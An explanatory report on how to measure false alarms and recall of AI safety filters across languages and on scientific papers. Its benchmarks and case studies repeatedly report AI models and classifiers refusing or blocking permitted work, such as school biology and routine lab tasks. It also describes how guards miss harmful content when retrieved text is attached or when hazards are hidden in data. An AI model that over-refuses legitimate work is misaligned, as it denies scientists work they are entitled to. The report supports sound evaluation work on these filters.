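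Even a guard with good training data can produce false alarms if the operator uses one threshold for all languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. One, a toxicity classifier, gave harmless French sentences a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese sentences a typical score of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of the French sentences and 57.8% of the Portuguese ones.

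Choosing which labels count as a flag also works like setting a threshold. Qwen3Guard labels text as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". When only "unsafe" counted, its smallest version flagged 40% to 50% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. Counting "controversial" as well raised the rate to 78% to 85%.

The keyword list, the simplest of the five systems, shows the reliance on vocabulary most clearly. It flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences but only 4.3% of the Arabic ones, because it matched far fewer Arabic words. It also missed every hateful Arabic sentence in the test. A hazard filter that looks for pathogen names would behave in much the same way, flagging more harmless pages in languages where its list is more complete.

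Trained models rely on similar shortcuts. In an older English test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four models classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, probably because harmless uses of profanity are common in training data and harmless uses of slurs are rare. Similarly, if the Japanese word for anthrax appeared only in weapons-related text in a filter's training data, the filter would tend to flag a veterinary page that used the word.

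### What balanced training data achieved

HaloGuard's developers corrected the imbalance by translating harmless examples along with harmful ones. A language model first writes pairs of English prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The harmless prompt keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as forensic work or journalism. The developers then translate both into 46 languages. The translated sets don't match exactly, because the translation models refuse to translate some of the harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language.

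Too many harmless translations also cause problems. When the developers added languages without limiting the mix of data, harmless translations grew to about two thirds of the data, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives these error rates for the released models:

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 4B |
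|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

The remedy seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script, where the guard flags harmless prompts about as often as it does in English. In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, both models still flag more than half of harmless prompts. The accompanying text makes the gap look wider by comparing the smaller model's rates with an English rate of 4.3%, an average over seven English benchmarks with different prompts. The 22.1% in the table is therefore the better comparison.

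The table has rows for groups only, but its overall averages reveal what the groups probably contain. *HaloGuard 1.0* also uses PolyGuardPrompts, a test made largely of translated prompts in 17 languages. Three of these fall in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group and ten in the European one, while English, Arabic, Hindi and Thai each stand alone. Weighting the smaller model's false positive rates accordingly gives

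(3 × 22.5 + 10 × 16.2 + 22.1 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) ÷ 17 = 23.9

The published average is also 23.9%, and the same weights reproduce the larger model's 19.2%. The "Indic" row therefore almost certainly covers only Hindi, not Tamil, and the "Southeast Asian" row only Thai, not Burmese. The seven African languages in the training data have no row.

The developers attribute the high rates in these two groups to a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, against 45.4% of the English data. But the share is even lower for the European group (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), which have far lower false alarm rates. The developers recommend adding more harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to the Indic data, though these already make up 55.4% of it, the largest share of any group. The cause of the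 false alarms in Hindi and Thai remains unknown, and a balanced training set does not guarantee a low rate in any particular language.

Faulty test labels are also an unlikely explanation. The developers reviewed 1,420 errors on their English benchmarks using their own rules, which may have favoured their guard. They decided that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label. Even under these rules, they attributed only 3% of the apparent false alarms to labelling mistakes.

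A retrieval filter could use the same pairing of hazardous and harmless examples. A hazardous Japanese protocol in the training data would come with a harmless Japanese page about the same organism, so that neither the script nor the organism's name predicts the label. HaloGuard's error rates don't apply to retrieval, because it judges prompts of up to 1,200 tokens and its developers state that it does not validate retrieved documents.

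### Why a badly read language can look fairly treated

The hate speech test by Sabadin and colleagues shows the problem with reporting only false alarms. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. The harmless ones are deliberately difficult. Some quote hateful remarks to reject them, and others contain ordinary profanity. The hateful ones contain no slurs or insults, so a system can't find them by looking for offensive words. Each language had roughly 900 harmless sentences and 140 hateful ones, though in most languages the researchers ran the slower guards on a sample of the harmless sentences.

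The researchers measured how well each system separates hateful sentences from harmless ones, using the probability that a random hateful sentence scores higher than a random harmless one. A system that guesses gets 0.5. The keyword list gives no scores, so they used its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that it labels correctly. They compared these results with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers.

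In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, so matching them is weak evidence that a system performs well.

Larger guards scored higher in most languages. Across nine languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. No threshold works well when the score is this close to chance, because lowering the threshold adds false alarms almost as fast as it catches more hate.

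Here are the two error rates for English and romanised Hindi:

| System | English, harmless flagged | English, hate missed | Romanised Hindi, harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
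| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% | 0.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Four of the five systems have their lowest false alarm rate of all eleven languages in romanised Hindi, but they also miss the most hate there, or tie for the most. Their low false alarm rates therefore don't show that they serve its speakers best. The keyword list has no false alarms because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and match nothing in the romanised text. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful sentences, so a system can detect hate in romanised Hindi.

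A measured false positive rate of 0.1% in Khmer is ambiguous in the same way. The filter may be precise, or it may not recognise anything in Khmer, and the operator can only tell which by measuring recall.

Sabadin and colleagues also argue that PolyGuard performs worst in Arabic on both missed hate speech and false alarms. There is good evidence for the first claim: PolyGuard missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic sentences, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. It also flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. But the evidence that Arabic speakers get more false alarms than others is much weaker, because PolyGuard's rates for harmless sentences spanned only 12.3 points across the eleven languages, and the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a span of 12.6.

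These were short, templated sentences about hate, and developers built the three guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, so the error rates don't transfer to weapons-related documents. The reason for reporting both rates still applies to those documents. The researchers also all have ties to a company that develops the kind of detection they recommend.

### Similar F1 scores with different false alarm rates

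F1 is the score developers most often publish for a guard, but two guards with nearly the same F1 can have very different false positive rates. Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts. Guard A catches 450 of the harmful texts and flags 50 of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 90.0 and a false positive rate of 10%. Guard B catches 420 and flags 20, which gives an F1 of 89.4 and a false positive rate of 4%. If one page in ten thousand were hazardous, guard A would flag about two and a half times as many pages as guard B.

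The chip company Exstill found a much larger gap when it tested its own guards against four others. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured F1 on public benchmarks in six languages. They also measured false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful: PHTest and the hardest thousand prompts of OR-Bench.

| Guard | F1, English prompts | F1, prompts in five other languages | PHTest flagged | OR-Bench flagged |
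|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exstill's guard, 4B | 88.9 | 87.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.9 | 88.3 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86.3 | 83.4 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 56.3 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Exstill's guard and Qwen3Guard score within about a point of each other on F1, but Qwen3Guard flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in one set and eleven times as many in the other. Exstill has an interest in this result. Llama Guard 4 also had few false alarms, but its F1 scores were much lower, especially outside English.

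Manohararajah and Thangarasa don't break down false alarms by language, so their comparison leaves open whether the advantage over Qwen3Guard holds in French or Chinese. It does show that an operator can't infer a false alarm rate from a multilingual F1 score.

### When the guard also reads the user's request

An operator may give the guard the user's request as context for judging the retrieved document. The request and the document can then be in different languages, which may affect the verdict even when the document stays the same.

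Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this with guards that check each of an AI agent's actions before it happens. They took 1,220 recorded steps, 868 of them harmless, and translated the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, leaving the actions and tool results unchanged. They also tested the original instructions with only the spacing changed, to see how often verdicts changed for no good reason.

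Several open guards with 12 billion parameters or more blocked more harmless steps after translation. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, had the largest increase. Its false positive rate rose by 4.7 percentage points with German instructions and by 5.0 with Amharic ones, or about 43 extra steps out of 868. The rate for Google's Gemma 4 12B rose by 2.8 points with Amharic. Qwen 3.8 27B was an exception among the larger open guards, blocking slightly fewer harmless steps in most of the languages. Some guards below 10 billion parameters missed more attacks instead, and the leading commercial models' results barely changed.

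Averages don't show how unevenly these errors are spread. For one Turkish instruction, the share of steps that one guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. A user whose wording happens to trigger the guard could have nearly all of the agent's steps blocked, while the average for Turkish changes by only a few points.

These guards check for unsafe actions and attacks on the agent. The material around the instruction was in English, so the experiment most closely resembles a filter that reads a Turkish question next to an English paper. Results might differ if the question were in English and the paper in Turkish.

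*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how adding retrieved text to a guard's input affects its judgements. The researchers attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and had five guards judge the queries with and without the passages. On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the judgements, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a miss. When the guards judged a model's answers instead, adding the passages to the query changed 8.4% of the judgements.

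In this experiment, guards read queries with documents attached but still judged whether the query or answer was harmful, so the results don't measure how well guards screen documents. They also aren't evidence that retrieval adds false alarms. On a separate set of 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of the judgements changed when documents were added, but most of the changes corrected an earlier false alarm, and the false positive rate fell. She et al. suggest that harmless encyclopaedia text makes these guards more likely to judge content "safe".

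Attaching even one passage changed many judgements, and attaching more had little further effect. Operators should therefore test a guard on exactly the input it will receive in use. A false positive rate measured on documents alone may not hold when the guard's prompt also includes the user's request.

### A test procedure

An operator is unlikely to find a ready-made test for false alarms in each language. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found only five that systematically measured errors on harmless text. Most relied at least partly on translated or synthetic material, which doesn't show how people write in a language.

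Collecting native material takes much less work for a retrieval filter than for a chat guard, because the web already has the documents, whereas someone has to write the chat prompts. The operator can run ordinary queries in Thai and keep a random sample of the pages the search tool returns. The sample should include the forms people use, such as romanised Hindi or text that mixes two languages. It should also cover the file formats the filter will accept, because parsing errors can cause false alarms too.

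To label the sample, the operator can treat unflagged pages as harmless and ask a reviewer to read only the flagged ones, because if one retrieved page in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 600 contains only 0.06 hazardous pages on average. At the 0.13 seconds per check estimated earlier, checking 600 pages in each of 50 languages would take about 65 minutes of GPU time.

If a language has a high false alarm rate, the operator can translate the flagged pages into English and run the filter again. The filter may have trouble with the language if the English versions pass, or with the subject if it still flags them. Running the filter on slightly altered copies of the same pages, like the respaced instructions that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used, would show how many verdicts change at random.

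To measure recall, the test also needs hazardous documents in the same language, or a safe substitute. One option is to translate the public biology abstracts that O'Brien and colleagues used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and have a biologist who speaks the language check the translation. Relying on translation is a weakness here too, but hazardous text originally written in the language is scarce and risky to collect. The operator should run this test at the threshold the filter will use, and report recall next to the false positive rate for each language.

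#### How many pages to test

If the filter flags none of 600 harmless pages, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below about 0.5%. With a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.995^600, or about 5%. A few false alarms in the sample mean that the operator needs more pages to support the same claim:

| False alarms found | Pages needed to bound the rate at 0.5% |
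|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | about 950 |
| 2 | about 1,260 |
| 3 | about 1,550 |

A stricter target needs a larger sample. To bound the rate at 0.05%, the operator needs about 6,000 pages without a single false alarm.

These numbers hold only if the pages are independent. If the 600 pages are ten pages from each of 60 theses, a filter that flags one page of a thesis will probably flag others. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of pages per thesis and r is the correlation between pages of the same thesis. With an assumed r of 0.3, the 600 pages are equivalent to about 162 independent pages, and finding no false alarms puts an upper bound of about 1.8% on the rate. Taking one page from each of 600 documents avoids the problem.

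The hateful sentences in Sabadin and colleagues' data came from only about 20 templates per language, so the differences expected by chance were about 1.7 times as large as they would have been with independent sentences.

Comparing false alarm rates across languages takes even more data. An operator needs roughly 860 pages in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 2%. For a difference between 0.5% and 1%, it needs about 4,700.

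When an operator ranks many languages by measured false alarm rate, some will look worse than others by chance, even if the filter treats them all alike. Suppose the actual rate is 0.5% in each of 50 languages and the operator tests 600 pages in each. The average language will have three false alarms, but the worst will most likely have seven or eight, a measured rate of 1.2% or 1.3%. Two or three languages will have none. The operator should test the worst-ranked language again with new pages before spending money on it.

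#### Reporting results by language

A useful report lists the number of pages, the number of false alarms and a confidence interval for each language, along with recall and the threshold.

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) is a precedent for reporting accuracy by language. Article 42 requires very large online platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official language of the member states. The Act doesn't prescribe test texts or a sample size, so figures from two platforms may not be comparable.

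The precedent is also narrow, because the duty covers content moderation on platforms and not documents that an AI model retrieves. It applies only to the EU's official languages, which leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for the risk assessments under Articles 34 and 35 to report performance in the languages of a service's actual users.

### False alarms over a research session

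In the earlier example, a query that opened 20 harmless pages had a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm at a false positive rate of 0.5%. A research session may well open 40 documents. The same calculation, again assuming independent errors, then gives:

| False positive rate per document | Chance of at least one false alarm in 40 documents | Average false alarms per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
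| 0.05% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 20 |
| 2% | 55% | 80 |

Suppose the filter's false alarm rate is 0.5% in English and 2% in Thai. Fewer than one in five English sessions would lose a document to a false alarm, compared with more than half of Thai sessions.

These are rates per document, but many guards check long papers in pieces, and HaloGuard's method flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. The 12-page English papers in the earlier estimate had three pieces each, so at a false alarm rate of 0.5% per piece, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 papers is 45%. In a language with a token premium of 2, the papers had six pieces each, which raises the chance to 70%.

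In practice, errors are correlated within a subject. Suppose 5% of sessions concern a subject on which the filter flags 8% of harmless documents, and the rate in all other sessions is about 0.1%. The overall average is still 0.5%, but only about 9% of sessions have a false alarm, about half as many as if errors were independent. Of the sessions on the difficult subject, 96% have at least one false alarm, and the filter flags an average of three of the 40 documents.

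An operator can measure this directly by replaying whole sessions in each language and counting the documents that the filter flags in each one.

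## Measuring false alarms on technical scientific text

False alarms cluster by subject, so the average false alarm rate for a language doesn't show how many of a virologist's papers the filter flags. Measuring that requires a separate test on scientific text and a decision about which flags count as mistakes. The published tests score models or guards on questions and tasks, not on retrieved papers.

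### Why harmless science resembles hazardous material

Harmless biology papers resemble hazardous ones partly because the work itself is similar. A laboratory that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic used both examples to explain why beneficial and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. The methods overlap even more, since laboratories copy DNA, grow cells and purify proteins in much the same way whether they work on yeast or on a dangerous virus. Their papers therefore share a lot of vocabulary.

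Retrieved papers are probably harder to judge than prompts. Quantities, temperatures and ordered steps help a classifier tell a hazardous protocol from a textbook, but harmless methods sections contain them too. A user can also explain their purpose in a prompt, whereas a paper doesn't show why the reader wants it.

More context may not settle whether an alarm is false. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026), but it could not determine whether their research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026).

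### Errors, safety margins and deliberate blocks

Suppose a filter withholds three documents from an immunologist: a school text on natural selection, a public health overview of vaccines against a regulated pathogen, and a detailed paper on modifying viruses for gene therapy.

Flagging the school text is an error, because the operator's rules allow it and nobody meant the filter to flag it. The rules also allow the vaccine overview, but it falls inside a safety margin. The operator has set the filter to flag documents somewhat short of the boundary, to catch hazardous ones that look almost harmless, and accepts that it will also catch some harmless ones. The block on the gene therapy paper is deliberate. The paper is legitimate research, but the operator restricts detailed methods of that kind because they could also help someone build a weapon.

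The immunologist loses all three documents, but only the school text is a classifier mistake, so the remedies differ. Better training data can fix plain errors. The operator can narrow the margin if the classifier becomes more accurate or if they accept more risk. Retraining will not release the gene therapy paper while the rules restrict it. That requires a change of rules or a verification programme for researchers.

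Developers don't always count these items the same way. In its August post on Fable 5, Anthropic describes requests inside the safety margin as false positives. In the cybersecurity passage of the Fable 5.1 system card, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block" and treats the margin separately. The same classifier would have a lower false positive rate under the system card's definition.

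This makes one of Anthropic's claims hard to interpret. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that biology is among the three categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates. If the rules restrict most dual-use biology, few biology blocks count as mistakes, so the false positive rate could be low even if biologists lose a great deal of work.

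### The Claude Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It reported at the time that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers every topic, so it could be accurate even if the safeguards triggered in nearly all of a biologist's sessions.

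A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the biology block was. Its author put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
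| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The author emphasizes that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but with 15 questions each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The author also calls all 43 blocks false positives. Since Anthropic had set out to block almost all biology, most of these blocks were probably within its safety margin, and the classifier was working roughly as intended.

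Anthropic said it started with such a broad classifier because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker capabilities not available anywhere else, and it judged that such misuse could be catastrophic. Building a precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

Critics objected that Anthropic was selling a scientific model that couldn't do science. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed as state of the art for research could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic's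 argument is sound for people in other fields, who got the model earlier with little disruption. Biologists got a model that handed most of their questions to Opus, but the alternative was no Fable 5 at all for some weeks, so they lost little by the early launch. They have a stronger complaint about how long the broad block lasted.

It lasted about two months. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now pass the classifier far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback,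 now to Opus 5, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

The 85% figure is impossible to judge without knowing the new classifier's recall. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them on hazardous requests, and the new one causes 150, the reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 10 hazardous requests or none. Anthropic states that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no number. The post also gives no breakdown by language or file format, and doesn't split the remaining fallbacks into errors, margin items and deliberate blocks.

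Fable 5 is more relevant to retrieval than most cases because the help page says that Anthropic's checks also review web search results and files, so a page the user never typed or saw can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays on the weaker model, and switching back may set off the classifier again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. A flagged document would presumably have the same effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, so an outside evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed it.

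Anthropic's sequence of starting broad and narrowing later would work less well for an operator extending a filter to Japanese. Anthropic was launching a new model, so users lost nothing they already had, but Japanese researchers may already be reading the pages that the new filter would withhold. A smaller group of users also sends fewer complaints, so the broad phase could easily last longer than two months.

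### SciHazard: harmless questions with hazardous vocabulary

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish a question's purpose from its vocabulary. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless questions across 12 disciplines, from biology and chemistry to economics and law. For each harmless question, they reused the trigger words of a hazardous one but changed the purpose to defence, detection or emergency response. One harmless question is how an emergency department should handle a patient who may have inhaled anthrax.

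Language models wrote the questions, and human annotators checked each one for specificity, factual accuracy and duplication. Li and colleagues don't list harmlessness among those checks, so the "harmless" label depends mainly on how the questions were generated.

These are the refusal rates for some of the 31 systems:

| System | Harmless refused | Hazardous refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 54.5% |
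| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 16.8% | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in the DeerFlow agent | 88.3% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in the WebThinker agent | 13.3% | 59.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones, although Li and colleagues don't mention GPT-5.4 when they discuss such inversions. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.4, because a model can answer a hazardous question safely without refusing it, and GPT-5.4's answers were the least harmful of any standard model's. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused hazardous questions at seven times the rate of harmless ones, so shared vocabulary doesn't make high false alarm rates inevitable.

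The three Qwen rows use the same underlying model, but its refusal rate on harmless questions ranged from 13% to 88% depending on the software around it. An operator may therefore learn very little about a product from a rate measured on its model alone. The agents' rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, so Li and colleagues probably gave them only 60 harmless questions. SciHazard tests whole models and research agents, so it can't isolate a filter, and the published rates combine all 12 disciplines.

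### BioSecBench-Refusal: routine research with data files

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to laboratory work. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each adapted from a published study, and 46 red-team tasks, which are fictional scenarios with a hidden hazard. Most of the tasks include data files that an AI agent has to open and analyse. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model use files and tools, and ran every task three times.

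Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine research tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, so systems that refused more red-team tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones.

The test's design produces part of the inversion. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious trigger words and put the hazard in the data. A filter that reacts to vocabulary will therefore do badly on this test. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that developers may reasonably draw the line in different places. Some refusals of routine tasks are thus deliberate blocks, and the benchmark cannot separate them from errors.

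It does separate refusals by the provider's filter from refusals by the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, the model's own refusal rate rose to 20%. A guard model always judges tasks this way, so an operator who uses a general model as a guard might see a similar increase.

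#### Six guard models on the same tasks

A follow-up comes closest to testing a filter alone. For LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the company behind part of the benchmark gave 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of the red-team tasks to six open guard models, with the contents of the data files pasted into the text. Llama Guard 4 flagged 22 of the 40 routine tasks, Qwen3Guard flagged 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 11 each. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the red-team tasks and gpt-oss-safeguard 24%. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine work but caught only 9% of the threats. (LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall score of about 28%, which doesn't fit: those two shares work out at 52%.)

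Forty tasks is a small sample, so Llama Guard 4's true rate of false alarms on such work could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%. Even the low end is far above the 7% to 11% that Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured for the same guard on general prompts. It flagged fewer of those prompts than Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard did, but it flagged the most biology tasks. An operator who chose a guard for its low false alarm rate on a general test could end up with the one that raises the most false alarms for biologists.

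The routine tasks that most guards flagged all named a familiar disease or hazard. Five of the six guards flagged a task on *Salmonella* genome tools, and four flagged one on an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the names alone triggered the flags. This is plausible, but LatchBio didn't test it by changing the names. The reasons given for the flags were often absurd, as when Qwen3Guard labelled work on malaria-carrying mosquitoes "Sexual Content".

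File formats also caused problems. WildGuard sometimes got stuck in a loop on long DNA sequences, repeating a phrase or generating more sequence instead of returning a verdict. A paper's supplementary files can contain such sequences.

### BioTIER: questions to permit and questions to refuse

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully made labels. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 questions by hand, and each question needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The refuse set has 398 questions. Of these, 249 are requests for the most dangerous information, which the researchers would refuse to nearly everyone, and 149 concern dual-use research, which they would open to verified scientists. The permit set has 144 questions that a model should always answer, including many close to the refusal boundary.

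SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* put the questions to 52 models through the developers' interfaces, so the results include the effect of any filter in front of the model. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the refuse set. In the permit set, most models answered over 98% of the questions. The exceptions were mainly Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Their refusals were concentrated in the themes near the boundary. The paper concludes that over-refusal of legitimate science is a minority problem.

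That conclusion depends on how the 149 dual-use questions are scored. BioTIER counts refusing them as correct, although many legitimate scientists would ask them. The benchmark measures errors and margin items well, but its permit score excludes the burden of deliberate blocks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER for a newer model, similarly warns that a high refusal rate does not measure the burden of refusing legitimate requests.

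A filter can evidently catch many more dangerous questions without blocking many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of the refuse set that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, after Google added refusals at the interface level. Its score on the permit set changed by at most about 2 percentage points. Still, 144 questions are too few to detect the false positive rates that matter for retrieval. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a false positive rate of 2%, at which more than half of 40-document sessions would have at least one paper wrongly blocked.

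The false-alarm rate for the same model varies widely between benchmarks. Sonnet 4.6 refused 75% of SciHazard's harmless questions and 24% of BioTIER's. GPT-5.5 failed on 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, counting the provider's filter, but refused about 2% or less of BioTIER's permit set.

| Test | Harmless items | Who vouched for them | What it tests | Harmless items refused or flagged |
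|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciHazard | 600 questions | Language models wrote them, people inspected them | Models and agents | 0% to 88% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 tasks | 14 experts, from published studies | Agents with the provider's filter | 7% to 74% |
| LatchBio's guard test | 40 of those tasks | The same experts | Guard models alone | 12% to 55%, for guards with a fixed threshold |
| BioTIER | 144 questions | 15 experts, three rounds of review | Models with the provider's filter | 0% to 24% |

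Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how close the harmless items are to the boundary. A false alarm rate on scientific text therefore means little without a description of the texts.

### Building a harmless test set from published papers

An operator needs documents in place of questions, and papers are plentiful. The sampling can work as it does for ordinary pages, but with queries that working scientists would type. It helps to sort the papers into groups: science with no connection to pathogens or toxins, general biology and medicine, and papers near the boundary, such as those on vaccines, diagnostics and toxicology. The operator should also record how large a share of real retrieval each group makes up, because the overall rate is a weighted sum:

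false positive rate = sum over groups of (share of harmless pages × false positive rate in the group)

Suppose papers near the boundary make up 2% of harmless pages and the filter flags 55% of them, as Llama Guard 4 did with routine biology tasks. If it flags 0.05% of everything else, the overall false alarm rate is about 1.15%, and those papers produce 96% of the false alarms. A random sample of 600 pages would contain only about a dozen of them, so the operator has to deliberately collect more and weight the results.

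The test should take one piece from each paper, chosen at random from the abstract, the methods section, a table or a supplementary file. Methods sections may well have the highest false alarm rate because they look most like protocols, and a test made only of abstracts would miss that. Tables and supplementary files should go through the same parser that the live system uses. The results should also include a "no valid verdict" category for cases like WildGuard's loops.

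Scientific papers are harder to label than ordinary web pages. Publication doesn't make a paper harmless, and near the boundary it isn't safe to assume that an unflagged paper is harmless. Experts should label every paper near the boundary before the filter runs, so that its results can't influence them. They need the operator's written rules and four labels: "allowed", "allowed but inside the margin", "dual-use and restricted", and "hazardous". A flag on an "allowed" paper is then clearly an error, and the operator can report flags on papers with the other labels separately.

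Experts often disagree when asked only how harmful a text is. Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate each of 173 model answers. Their agreement on overall harm was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.81 for how complete the answer was as a set of instructions, and to 0.77 for how much it added to public knowledge. Retrieved papers are already public, so the last question would need rewording, perhaps to ask how much a paper adds to a standard textbook. Each answer took 1.47 hours, plus 0.62 hours for each of two reviews. At that pace, 100 papers would take about 270 hours, though papers should go faster because Li's raters also had to write a plan of action for every answer.

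Matched documents can show what triggers the filter. The questions in *RefusalBench* (2026) come in groups of three that share a task and differ only in the biological target and its risk class. The equivalent for papers would be diagnostic-test studies that use similar methods on a common cold virus, a livestock virus and Ebola. An operator can also replace the organism's name with a neutral placeholder in a copy of each flagged paper. If the flag disappears, the filter was probably responding to the name. LatchBio's results are a good reason to run this experiment.

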